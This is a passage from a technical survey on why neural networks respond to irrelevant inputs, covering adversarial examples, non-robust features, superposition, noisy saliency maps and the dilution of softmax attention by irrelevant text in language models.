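Gradient descent from zero weights can only produce a weighted sum of the training inputs. If all of them count equally, the learned weights are

$$u=\frac{r}{\sqrt\gamma}\,\theta+\frac{r}{\gamma n}\sum_{i=1}^n v_i,$$

where $r=1$ gives exactly the right response to the strong direction. The second term is what Ranade and Sahai call the nuisance residue. Every training input contains some nuisance, so any model built from these inputs that responds to the strong direction has a residue too. Averaging more examples shrinks it, because the nuisance parts point in different directions. Its squared length is $r^2d/(\gamma^2n)$.

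On a random test input, the residue adds its squared length to the error. An attacker who wants to keep the correct answer unchanged may move the input only along nuisance directions. With a typical change of $\delta$ per input, the total length of the change is $\delta\sqrt d$, and lining it up with the residue gives

$$\text{test error}=(r-1)^2+\frac{r^2d}{\gamma^2n},\qquad \text{output change under attack}=\frac{\delta\, r\,d}{\gamma\sqrt n}.$$

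The table uses $\gamma=100$, $d=50{,}000$, $\delta=0.1$ and $r=1$.

| Training examples | Test error | Output change under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 7.1 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.0005 | 0.5 |
| 50,000 | 0.0001 | 0.22 |

With 500 examples, the model's error is 1 per cent of the label's variance, yet an attack can shift its output by more than two standard deviations of the label. Reducing that shift to half a standard deviation takes 20 times as many examples.

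The model with $r=1$ does not fit its training labels. With 500 examples, it predicts 2 for every training input, although each label is 1. The smallest weights that fit the labels have $r=0.5$, which halves the output change to 1.1 but raises the test error to 0.25. Ranade and Sahai show that a single pass through the data with large steps can come close to $r=1$. Their calculation is exact only for this idealised linear problem.

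### Weak features that really predict the label

The small weights discussed so far are mistakes because the best possible predictor doesn't have them. In 2019, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argued that an attacker exploits patterns that predict the label even on new data but can be reversed by a small change to the input.

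They define a feature as any function $\phi$ of the input. For labels $y=\pm1$, a feature is useful but non-robust if

$$\mathbb E\big[y\,\phi(x)\big]>0\qquad\text{but}\qquad \mathbb E\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,\phi(x+\delta)\Big]\le0,$$

where $\delta$ ranges over the changes that the attacker may make. More data won't remove a network's response to such a feature, just as it doesn't remove a shortcut.

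*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, describes a model with one strong input and many weak ones. The strong input equals the label $y$ in 95 per cent of examples and has the opposite sign in the rest. The weak inputs, say 10,000 of them, each have mean $0.03\,y$ and variance 1. A single weak input is almost useless, but the average of them all has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so a classifier that uses the sign of the average is right 99.9 per cent of the time. An attacker who changes every weak input by 0.06 can move the average from $0.03\,y$ to $-0.03\,y$, which makes that classifier wrong 99.9 per cent of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong input is right 95 per cent of the time, with or without the attack.

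No classifier can avoid this trade-off. Let $a$ be its error rate when the strong input is correct and $b$ its error rate when the strong input is wrong. Its ordinary error is $0.95a+0.05b$. After the attack, an example whose strong input is correct looks exactly like an unattacked example of the other class whose strong input is wrong. The classifier gets the attacked example right only if it gets the unattacked one wrong, which has probability $b$. When the strong input is wrong, the same reasoning gives probability $a$, so accuracy under attack is at most $0.95b+0.05a$. If the ordinary error is 1 per cent, $b$ can't exceed 0.2, and accuracy under attack can't exceed 19 per cent.

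To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on attacked images:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. They changed each training image slightly, by an L2 norm of at most 0.5, so that the network assigned it to a chosen target class.
3. They gave each changed image the label of its target class. To a person, these images look unchanged and wrongly labelled.
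4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

With randomly chosen target classes, the new network classified 63.3 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. When the target was always the next class in the list, the network reached 43.7 per cent. In the second version, the visible content of every training image was paired with the wrong label, so a network that relied on that content would have scored close to zero. Starting weights and chance correlations can't explain these results, because neither would help the network classify new images.

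*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the same design to medical classification tasks and also finds useful non-robust features. Relying on these features can cause errors even without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones.

### Attacks that carry no such features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objected that the result depends on the method used to find the attacks. An ordinary attack follows the gradient towards the target class. An attack meant to make the network classify a dog as an aeroplane may make the picture slightly bluer, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. It then adds a real feature of the target class, even if the network would have been fooled without it.

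Nakkiran therefore built attacks that leave such features out. He trained ten further networks on the same data from different random starts. For an image $x$ with true class $y$ and target class $t$, he searched for a small change that minimises

$$L(f,x,t)+\frac1{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,y).$$

The first term makes the attacked network $f$ choose the target, and the second keeps the other ten networks correct. He then repeated the training experiment with the next class as the target. The table gives his results on CIFAR-10 when each pixel could change by up to 8/255.

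| | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy after training on attacked images, correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Same network, scored against next-class labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

His attacks fooled the original network almost every time, but a new network learned nothing useful from them. It learned the visible content instead, so it predicted the next class, in line with its training labels.

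He also constructed a problem with no weak features to exploit. Every image is all black or all white, with a little random noise in each pixel, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand a change of 0.9 per pixel. After a ResNet-18 had fitted 10,000 such images almost perfectly, including the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped its prediction on nearly every test image. The same network was robust after one pass through the data, but lost that robustness later, when it used pixel noise to fit the wrong labels. The running example acquires its chance weights in the same way.

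Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so correcting a network's other faults won't remove every adversarial example. They also doubted that a slight blue tint could explain their result, because the visible content pointed to a different class and should have outweighed the tint. Both replies are reasonable, and the two sets of experiments are compatible.

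Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how often each kind of attack occurs. They trained four copies of the attacked network from different random starts. They then scored each attack by dividing the change it caused in the copies' average output by the typical difference in output between clean images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the attack changed the copies' output about as much as a real change of class would, while a score near 0 means that it exploited a weakness specific to the attacked network.

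Small attacks on CIFAR-10 often had scores near 0, while most attacks above a certain size had high scores. After random flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts, 95 per cent of ordinary attacks still produced the target class, but 86 per cent of attacks designed not to transfer went back to the correct class.

If useful non-robust features were the only cause of adversarial examples, ordinary training on images without them should give a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues made a dataset intended to contain only robust features. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, a network trained on it had a robust accuracy of 2.0 per cent, compared with 61.6 per cent for adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues found that the dataset's images still contained non-robust features, which would explain the gap. The experiment therefore doesn't settle how robust a network would be without such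 features.

### More features than neurons

A network can also become sensitive to an irrelevant input because it has too few neurons to keep its features separate. Interpretability researchers describe a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with 20 neurons can have only 20 perpendicular directions, so if it represents 100 features, some of their directions must overlap. This arrangement is called superposition.

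Let feature $i$ have strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, with length 1, so that the layer's activations are $h=\sum_i a_iv_i$. Reading out feature $j$ gives

$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

The overlaps $v_j\cdot v_i$ act as small unwanted weights on the other features when the network reads feature $j$. On ordinary inputs only a few features are active, so their combined effect on the reading stays small. An attacker can change all the features slightly, choosing the sign of each change to do the most harm. With 100 random directions in 20 dimensions, the overlaps average about 0.18 in absolute value. Changing each of the other 99 features by 0.1 in this way moves the reading by about 1.8, compared with 0.1 for the same size change to feature $j$ itself.

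Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in a small network that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstructs them. The rarer each feature is in the data, the more features the network fits into those units. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per hidden unit, apart from a dip when the features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training lowered both the vulnerability and the number of features per hidden unit.

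Gorton and Lewis couldn't change superposition directly in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, so they looked for signs of it using sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features at a time. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately than those of the ordinary network, which suggests that adversarially trained networks have less superposition. In the last stage of the ordinary network, an image activated 126 autoencoder features on average before an attack and 351 after it. Both results fit the theory that superposition makes networks vulnerable to attack, but neither shows that it causes this network's vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis say they can't estimate how much it contributes.

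*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) links this account to non-robust features. Using the same kind of small network, Elimadi multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2, and called the weak ones non-robust. Adversarial training removed exactly those 70 from the network at all four sparsity levels he tried, while ordinary training kept all 100 at two of those levels. With fewer features left to store, the network had less superposition.

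His setup makes this outcome likely. At a sparsity of 0.9, the allowed attack has a length of about 0.9, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. The attack can overwhelm any weak feature, so the network gains little by keeping it. The result also complicates Gorton and Lewis's argument. If adversarial training works by discarding fragile features, the fall in superposition may be a by-product of robustness rather than its cause.

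*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. In its artificial task, each class has its own inputs, and the correct class is the one whose inputs have the largest sum. A linear network has to pass this information through a layer with fewer units than there are classes. When the network decides between two classes, it should ignore the inputs that belong to the others, but it can't because the class directions overlap.

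Stevinson and colleagues derived the best attack from these overlaps. The attacks they found by gradient descent had a cosine similarity to it of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. This agreement is unsurprising, because in a linear network the formula is the input gradient, which such an attack follows anyway. Their result on transfer is more informative. As separately trained networks came to arrange their features more alike, the share of attacks that carried over between them rose from 5 to 98 per cent. Shamir and colleagues' account did not explain this kind of transfer. Stevinson and colleagues also found the predicted pattern of attacks in image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't necessary for it.

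### How much each cause explains

The L1 arithmetic applies to all of these accounts, which differ only in where the small weights come from. None of the experiments measures how much each source contributes to a real network's vulnerability, and the shares would not have to add up to 100 per cent. In Nakkiran's main test, about half of the ordinary attacks also fooled a new network, so at least that half used something the two networks had in common. His other attack succeeded on 98.6 per cent of images while using almost nothing the two networks had in common. Nearly every image was vulnerable to an attack specific to one network and about half were also vulnerable to a shared one, so removing one weakness would leave the other.

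The accounts do make different predictions about what happens when one retrains the network.

| Source of the small weights | Attack works after a new random start | Attack works after training on a new sample | Training on attacked images helps on clean ones | More data removes the weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged starting weights | No | No | No | No |
| Chance correlations | Yes | No | No | Slowly |
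| Weak predictive features | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Superposition | If the features are arranged alike | If the features are arranged alike | Possibly | Not by itself |

These predictions are clearest for linear models. In deep networks, the random start can also affect which chance patterns a network fits.

The second and third columns show a gap in the existing measurements. Nakkiran and Crawford et al. each trained their comparison networks on the same images as the attacked network, so an attack that transfers between these networks could exploit either a feature that truly predicts the label or a chance pattern that they all fitted. To distinguish these two cases, one could split the training images into two halves and attack a network trained on one half using networks trained on the other. Isolating superposition would require varying a layer's width while keeping the data and accuracy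 the same.

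## Why attribution maps are noisy

The small unwanted weights that help an attacker also add speckle to attribution maps. The simplest of these maps, the saliency map, is the input gradient drawn as a picture. An image network computes a score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$ and then converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $e^{S_c}/\sum_k e^{S_k}$. The saliency map for class $c$ is

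$$M_c(x)=\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x},$$

with one number for each colour value of each pixel. Researchers usually differentiate the score, because the gradient of the probability shrinks towards zero as the network becomes confident.

The map is usually brighter on the object, but bright pixels are also scattered across the background. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *SmoothGrad* that nobody can tell in advance whether these scattered pixels reflect how the network classifies or have a more superficial cause. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still treats the question as unsettled.

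Part of the visible noise comes from how people draw the map. A few pixels usually have much larger gradients than the rest, which can leave the picture almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore lower every value above the 99th percentile to that percentile. In the running example, the map is the list of weights, and the 99th percentile of their absolute values is about 0.05. After capping, the relevant input, with its weight of 1, looks only as bright as ten of the constant inputs. A typical constant input is about half that bright, and a typical noise input about a sixth. The brightest speckle comes from the constant inputs, which are zero in every example and have never affected a prediction.

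### Possible causes

A noisy attribution map may be accurate, because the network may rely on scattered pixels. This is plausible because Carter and colleagues found that 5 per cent of an image's pixels can be enough for a confident prediction.

Smilkov and colleagues suspected that attribution maps are noisy because the gradient changes abruptly between nearby inputs, as it can in a ReLU network when the input crosses from one linear region to the next. They tracked the gradient of a single pixel while gradually adding a tiny amount of random noise to an image. The images all looked the same to a person, and the network classified every one correctly, but the pixel's gradient changed substantially relative to the largest in the map. The gradient at one input may therefore be a poor guide to how the network responds to nearby inputs.

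Another cause is saturation, which can give important pixels small or zero gradients. Suppose the score contains the term $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_j)$, which rises as $x_j$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x_j=2$ the gradient is zero, although setting $x_j$ to 0 would lower the score by 1. Saturation can't make an irrelevant pixel bright by itself, but if the object's gradients are small, scaling the map for display makes the background look brighter.

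Kim and colleagues proposed that irrelevant signals pass through the ReLU units because the network never learned to filter them out. A later proposal, called feature leakage, is that the map for one image also highlights places where useful features appear in other images. More than one of these causes can contribute to the same map.

### A patch that carries no information

In the random-patch experiment from the first section, Kim and colleagues used a small network with four convolutional layers. It reached 73.1 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the patch and 74.6 per cent without it. They reported the nonzero gradients for the inner 8 × 8 pixels of the patch, because the first layer's 3 × 3 filters mix the outer pixels with the real image.

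The first section described the patch as new random pixels for each image, but Kim and colleagues' account is ambiguous. They write that they used the same patch for all images in a later version of the test. If so, the patch was a constant input, and some of its gradient could come from starting weights that training left unchanged. Either way, the patch carried no information about the label, so the experiment shows that saliency maps can highlight uninformative pixels.

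They next blocked hidden activations in either the object or the background of 100 correctly classified images, and measured how far the correct class stayed ahead of the runner-up. Blocking the object reduced this lead more than blocking the background. But by eye, the filters seemed about equally likely to be active in both regions.

This supports their ReLU explanation up to a point. The gradient on a background pixel is the sum over all paths through active units, so it is zero only if every path is closed or the paths cancel. Standard training doesn't reward closing them. Kim and colleagues also found that background gradients were fairly small in late layers and grew towards the input. The explanation covers how the irrelevant signal gets through, but not where the weights on those paths come from. They could be left over from initialization, fitted to chance patterns, or part of filters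 that the network needs for the object and applies everywhere.

A pixel can also have a nonzero gradient without affecting the network's decisions. The pixel may not vary in practice, or its effect may be much smaller than the winning class's lead. A pixel can also raise every class score by the same amount. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the probabilities don't change, but each class's map still highlights the pixel. Taking the gradient of the difference between the top two scores avoids this last problem.

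### Maps from thirty networks

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured how much a map depends on chance events in training. They trained 30 ResNet-18 networks from different random starts on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. The networks were about equally good, with validation accuracies between 87.4 and 89.1 per cent. For each image, they computed the average $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of every pixel's gradient across the networks, and defined

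$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\|\mu\|_2}{\|\sigma\|_2}.$$

Across three architectures and two datasets, this signal-to-noise ratio was between 0.44 and 0.59, so the noise was roughly twice as large as the signal. The expected squared length of one network's map is $\|\mu\|_2^2+\|\sigma\|_2^2$. The part the networks share makes up 26 per cent of this at a ratio of 0.59 and 16 per cent at 0.44. For comparison, thirty maps of pure noise would give a ratio of about 0.18, because their average isn't exactly zero. In some hand-picked images, such as one of a golf ball, two networks highlighted almost entirely different areas.

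The starting weights seem to cause only a small part of this variation. When Woerl and colleagues gave every network the same starting weights and varied only the rest of training, such as the choice of batches, the ratio rose from 0.69 to 0.83. The starting weights account for only about an eighth of the noise variance, by a rough calculation from these two figures. Most of the variance apparently arises because small differences during training lead to different solutions.

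Woerl and colleagues also trained networks of many designs on FashionMNIST, 20 for each design, with one to four convolutional layers and 4 to 128 filters. The ratio rose roughly with the square root of the width, which they attribute to averaging over more paths through the network. It fell with depth, and fell sharply when they added ReLU units or max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. The simplest linear networks had by far the highest ratios. This fits the running example, where two models trained on the same data end up with the same weights on all the inputs that vary.

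Averaging the maps of $n$ networks reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt n$, so 30 networks would raise a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.59 to about 3.2. But averaging reduces only what differs between the networks. In the running example, it would shrink the random weights on the constant inputs but wouldn't change the chance weights on the noise inputs, and it wouldn't remove a shortcut.

The average map also doesn't describe any single network. A scientist who trains a network to find out which features of a tissue sample predict an outcome would want the average, but an engineer checking one network before deployment needs that network's own map, including the parts other networks don't share, because the network does respond to those inputs.

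More elaborate attribution methods vary between networks too. The table gives ratios for ResNet-18 on Imagenette.

| Method | How it scores pixels | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Average contribution over many combinations of pixels | 0.39 |
| Input gradient | Slope of the class score | 0.59 |
| SmoothGrad | Average over noisy copies of the image | 0.68 |
| Integrated Gradients | Average gradient along a path from a blank image | 0.70 |
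| LIME | Simple model fitted to the network's outputs on altered copies | 1.00 |
| GradCAM | Activations and gradients in the last convolutional layer | 2.36 |

GradCAM has the highest ratio, but its maps have a low resolution.

### Gradients on an empty block

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether pixels with larger gradients really matter more. Their measure, DiffROAR, works as follows:

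1. Rank the pixels of every image by the size of their gradient in a trained network.
2. Keep the top $k$ per cent in each image, set the rest to zero, and train a new network on the results.
3. Do the same with the bottom $k$ per cent.
4. Subtract the second network's test accuracy from the first's.

If $A$ is the ranking method and $P$ the test accuracy after retraining, then

$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(A,k)=P\big(A_k^{\text{top}}\big)-P\big(A_k^{\text{bottom}}\big).$$

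A random ranking scores zero on average. Retraining matters because a network trained only on full images might fail on mostly black ones, no matter which pixels remain.

For fully connected networks, the score was positive on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and about zero on FashionMNIST. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet images sorted into ten groups, it was negative whenever $k$ was below about 40 per cent, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful to a new network than those with the largest. Adversarially trained networks had clearly positive scores on all four datasets. With 20 per cent of the pixels kept, three other architectures scored about −5, 1 and 2 percentage points after standard training, and roughly 15 after adversarial training.

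Shah and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this test, which is that the new network may learn different features from the original one. The positions of the remaining pixels may also reveal the class, as in Carter and colleagues' experiment. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew which part of each image was relevant. Each image consists of two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, always holds the same square pattern.

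Both standard and adversarially trained networks reached 99.99 per cent accuracy on new images, and setting the null block to zero changed almost none of their predictions. Even so, the standard networks' gradients highlighted both the null block and the digit, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues then put the digit in the top block of every image. The standard networks' gradients now highlighted the digit and were weak on the null block. This is good evidence for feature leakage, because the null block's pattern was as uninformative as before, and the only difference was that no digit ever appeared there. If the earlier strong gradients on the null block had come from unfiltered signals from the pattern itself, moving all the digits to the top should not have weakened them.

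A small example shows how leakage arises. Let the input have ten numbers. One of the first five, at a random position, equals the label, $+1$ or $-1$, and everything else is zero. The function

$$f(x)=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5$$

classifies every example correctly. If the label is in $x_3$, only $x_3$ contributes to the output, but the gradient is 1 at all five positions. For a more general version of this problem and a very wide network with one hidden layer, Shah and colleagues proved that a max-margin solution of this kind exists. Its gradient has the same size at every position where the signal can appear and is zero at positions where it never appears.

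The gradient correctly indicates that the output would rise if a positive number appeared at position 5, but this isn't evidence that position 5 contributed to the current prediction.

Leakage is also a real weakness. An attacker who can change each number by 0.35 can move the sum by 1.75, which is more than enough to reverse its sign. A function that withstands this attack has to ignore small values, for example

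$$g(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{5}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_j-0.5)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_j-0.5)\big].$$

When the label is in $x_3$, the gradient of $g$ is 1 at position 3 and zero elsewhere. When Shah and colleagues trained a network on this problem against attacks of size 0.35, its gradients likewise highlighted only the position that held the label.

They also checked whether the noise on ordinary images was left over from the random initial weights. On four datasets, the gradients after training were at least ten times larger than the gradients before training and uncorrelated with them. Initial weights that training left unchanged therefore seem to contribute little to these maps. This is consistent with the theory in the second section, because natural images have few directions that never vary.

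### Cleaning the map leaves the network unchanged

SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues introduced, averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image:

$$\hat M_c(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n M_c(x+\xi_i),\qquad \xi_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

SmoothGrad recommends adding noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and reports little improvement from using more than 50 noisy copies of an image. For 200 randomly chosen images, its maps consistently looked more coherent than plain gradient maps. The comparison was visual because there was no correct map to check against.

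*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that, with enough copies, the averaged map is the exact gradient of a smoothed function, $\mathbb E\,S_c(x+\xi)$, not of the network's own score. Averaging absolute values instead gives a map that is not the gradient of any smoothed model. SmoothGrad removes jumps in the gradient. The running example is a linear model, whose gradient is the same everywhere, so SmoothGrad returns exactly the original map.

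Kim and colleagues' method, Rectified Gradient, changes how the gradient passes back through each ReLU. Let $a$ be a unit's activation and $R$ the gradient arriving from the layer above. The ordinary rule passes $R$ on if $a>0$. Rectified Gradient passes it on only if

$$a\cdot R>\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a high percentile of these products within the layer, typically the 98th. At the end it multiplies the result by the input and drops negative values. One version of the method gave the planted patch less attribution than any other method they tested.

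They also compared methods by removing or keeping the highest-ranked pixels and retraining. Lower scores are better.

| Method | Removing top pixels | Keeping top pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.556 | 0.444 |
| Saliency map | 0.557 | 0.446 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.554 | 0.444 |
| Gradient × input | 0.541 | 0.418 |
| Rectified Gradient | 0.539 | 0.338 |

Plain gradients and SmoothGrad did no better than chance. In the removal test, multiplying the gradient by the input alone gave nearly all of Rectified Gradient's advantage. Rectified Gradient's threshold helped much more in the other test.

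Neither method changes the network's weights, so the network stays exactly as sensitive as before. A cleaner map may even hide a weakness. If an engineer displayed only the largest 2 per cent of weights in the running example, almost all of the 1,000 noise inputs would disappear from the map, but an attacker could still use them. Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise to the training images also made maps clearer. Unlike the other two methods, this changes the network itself.

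Some cleaning methods produce maps that barely depend on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this. One replaces the trained weights with random ones, and the other trains the network on randomly assigned labels. A map that explains what the network learned should change in both cases. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values at every ReLU and produces very sharp maps, failed. Kim and colleagues show that Guided Backpropagation multiplied by the input is the same as Rectified Gradient with a threshold of zero. They argue that higher thresholds avoid the problem, and found that Rectified Gradient's maps usually changed when an adversarial example changed the predicted class.

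The results of these tests depend on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the tests on images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this version, as plain gradients did, because its maps highlighted the object that mattered and looked different from those of a random network. Failing the original test is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that a method is insensitive to the network on every task.

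Passing the tests doesn't rule out feature leakage either. Shah and colleagues tried SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and two other methods on standard BlockMNIST networks, and all five highlighted the null block.

### Clear maps, stable maps and faithful maps

Networks that resist adversarial examples tend to have clearer maps. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explain this through alignment, which measures how closely the map resembles the image. For a score $\Psi$ whose sign decides between two classes,

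$$\alpha(x)=\frac{|x\cdot\nabla\Psi(x)|}{\|\nabla\Psi(x)\|_2}.$$

A linear classifier without a bias, $\Psi(x)=z\cdot x$, has gradient $z$, so its alignment is $\alpha(x)=|z\cdot x|/\|z\|_2$. This equals its robustness at $x$, which is the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary.

Etmann and colleagues trained networks of varying robustness by penalizing the input gradient. On both MNIST and ImageNet, networks with higher median robustness also had higher median alignment, although the increase levelled off on MNIST. Within a single network, the two were strongly correlated across images on MNIST but not visibly correlated on ImageNet. A clear map of one photograph is therefore not evidence that the network is robust on that photograph.

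Later studies tested whether clear maps have other desirable properties. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) compared standard and adversarial training on three datasets. Adversarial training concentrated the CIFAR-10 maps on fewer pixels, raising the Gini index, which measures how unevenly attribution is spread across pixels, from 0.49 to 0.68. The maps also changed less when the researchers added noise to the image.

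The ratio of changes in the map to changes in the network's output got slightly worse on all three datasets. This is hard to interpret because adversarially trained networks change their outputs less under noise, which can make the ratio worse even if their maps are also steadier.

Adversarial training made the maps only slightly more faithful, if at all. Bhusal and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels and, without retraining the model, measured how quickly accuracy fell. Adversarial training raised the score for plain gradients (higher is better) from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10, left it at 0.13 on Imagenette and lowered it from 0.22 to 0.21 on FashionMNIST. Shah and colleagues had found a much larger benefit with their retraining test. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) notes that the results of such tests depend on how many pixels are changed at a time, what replaces them,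 and whether the test tracks the predicted class or the true one.

Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate maps from 1 to 5. When asked whether a map made them trust the classification, the students gave an average of 2.02 for standard training and 3.08 for adversarial training. Adversarially trained networks had clearer maps, and the students seem to have trusted those networks more, even though they were about ten percentage points less accurate on ordinary images from the study's two datasets.

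An attacker can also target the map itself. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) searches for small changes to an image that alter the map as much as possible while keeping the output nearly the same. It scales the original and altered maps to length 1, then scores each change by the distance between them, minus a penalty for any change in the output. For a ResNet-50 with standard training on Imagenette, the average score was 0.61, which corresponds to rotating the map by about 36 degrees. Adversarial training lowered it to 0.21. Raising the learning rate close to the point where training becomes unstable lowered it to 0.10, and accuracy rose from 77 to 83 per cent. A network's training settings can therefore affect its maps as much as methods designed to stabilise them.

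A stable map can still be useless, since a map that is the same for every image is perfectly stable. The most stable maps in this comparison came from a network whose ReLU units the researchers had replaced with a smoother function after training. The network scored 0.00, but its accuracy was 10 per cent, no better than guessing among ten classes.

Raising the learning rate often didn't make attention maps, which show how strongly a transformer draws on each part of its input, more stable. Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute this to the softmax function, which makes the attention weights add up to 1. Higher learning rates concentrated attention on fewer parts of the image, and a small change to the image could then shift it to other parts. When they replaced softmax with a version that doesn't force the weights to add up to 1, higher learning rates did make the attention maps more stable,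 though the result depended on the activation function.

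## Irrelevant text in language models

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its input is everything in its context, which often includes documents, search results or earlier conversation unrelated to the question. Such text is irrelevant, as defined in the first section, if it adds no information about the answer beyond what the question provides. Irrelevant text still affects the model's output, partly because of softmax attention.

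The irrelevant text discussed here contains no instructions. Prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in a document and the model carries it out, is a different problem.

### Why softmax never shuts a token out

Most language models are transformers, whose layers contain many attention heads. A head computes a score $z_i$ and a vector $v_i$ for each token it can see, and outputs a weighted average of the vectors:

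$$o=\sum_i\alpha_i v_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Softmax attention gives every token some weight because an exponential is never zero. The weights add up to 1, so any weight on irrelevant tokens reduces the weight on relevant ones.

If one token holds the answer and its score is 8 higher than that of each of $n$ irrelevant tokens, its weight is $e^8/(e^8+n)$, where $e^8\approx2{,}981$.

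| Irrelevant tokens | Weight on each | Their total weight | Weight on the relevant token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00032 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.00025 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.000077 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 100,000 | 0.0000097 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that this dilution is unavoidable when the scores stay within fixed bounds, as they do in a transformer with a finite vocabulary. Keeping a weight of 0.9 on the relevant token among $n$ irrelevant ones requires a score gap of $\ln(9n)$, which is 6.8 for 100 irrelevant tokens and 13.7 for 100,000.

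The effect of irrelevant tokens on the head's output depends on whether their vectors cancel. If the 10,000 tokens in the third row have vectors of length 1 in random directions, their weighted sum is only about 0.008 long, compared with 0.23 for the relevant token. If they all point the same way, the sum is 0.77 long. Small weights were useful to an attacker for the same reason, since aligned changes add up instead of mostly cancelling as random ones do.

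Later layers may still cancel the effect. If long contexts always add a similar vector, training can adjust later weights to subtract it. Other heads may also score the relevant token further above the irrelevant ones, and the most probable next token changes only if the disturbance exceeds its lead over the alternatives. Small attention weights on irrelevant text are therefore weak evidence of distraction. Comparing the model's answers with and without that text is a better test.

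### Inside the model

*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) traced the effect through five open models, the largest with 8 billion weights. Its running example is the prompt "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful" before the prompt lowered the logit of "Berlin" (its score before the final softmax) by 1.1. A longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3, and a sentence stating the answer raised it by 4.8.

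The attention heads that pick answers out of helpful text attended little to irrelevant text. But when the researchers replaced the outputs of all middle-layer heads at the last position with those from a run without the irrelevant text, they reversed 41 to 90 per cent of the drop in the logit. Blocking the same heads from attending to the irrelevant text raised the logit by at most 0.17. Most of the disturbance apparently reached these heads indirectly, through activations that the text had already changed.

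Kukreja and colleagues also found individual heads that supported the right answer less when they attended to the irrelevant text. In some of these heads, attention had moved from the question to the added text. Support from these heads fell mainly because the question contributed less, as dilution would predict, and not because the added text counted against the answer. Blocking attention to the added text in about ten heads per model, roughly 1 per cent of the total, recovered 57 per cent of the lost accuracy on four tasks and largely preserved the benefit of helpful text.

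Larger models aren't necessarily less sensitive to irrelevant text. *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) measured how much a context raises the logits of the words it contains in the Cerebras-GPT family. Irrelevant context raised these logits by 3.02 in the smallest model and 4.61 in the largest, while false statements about the question's subject raised them by 9.69 in the smallest and 2.30 in the largest.

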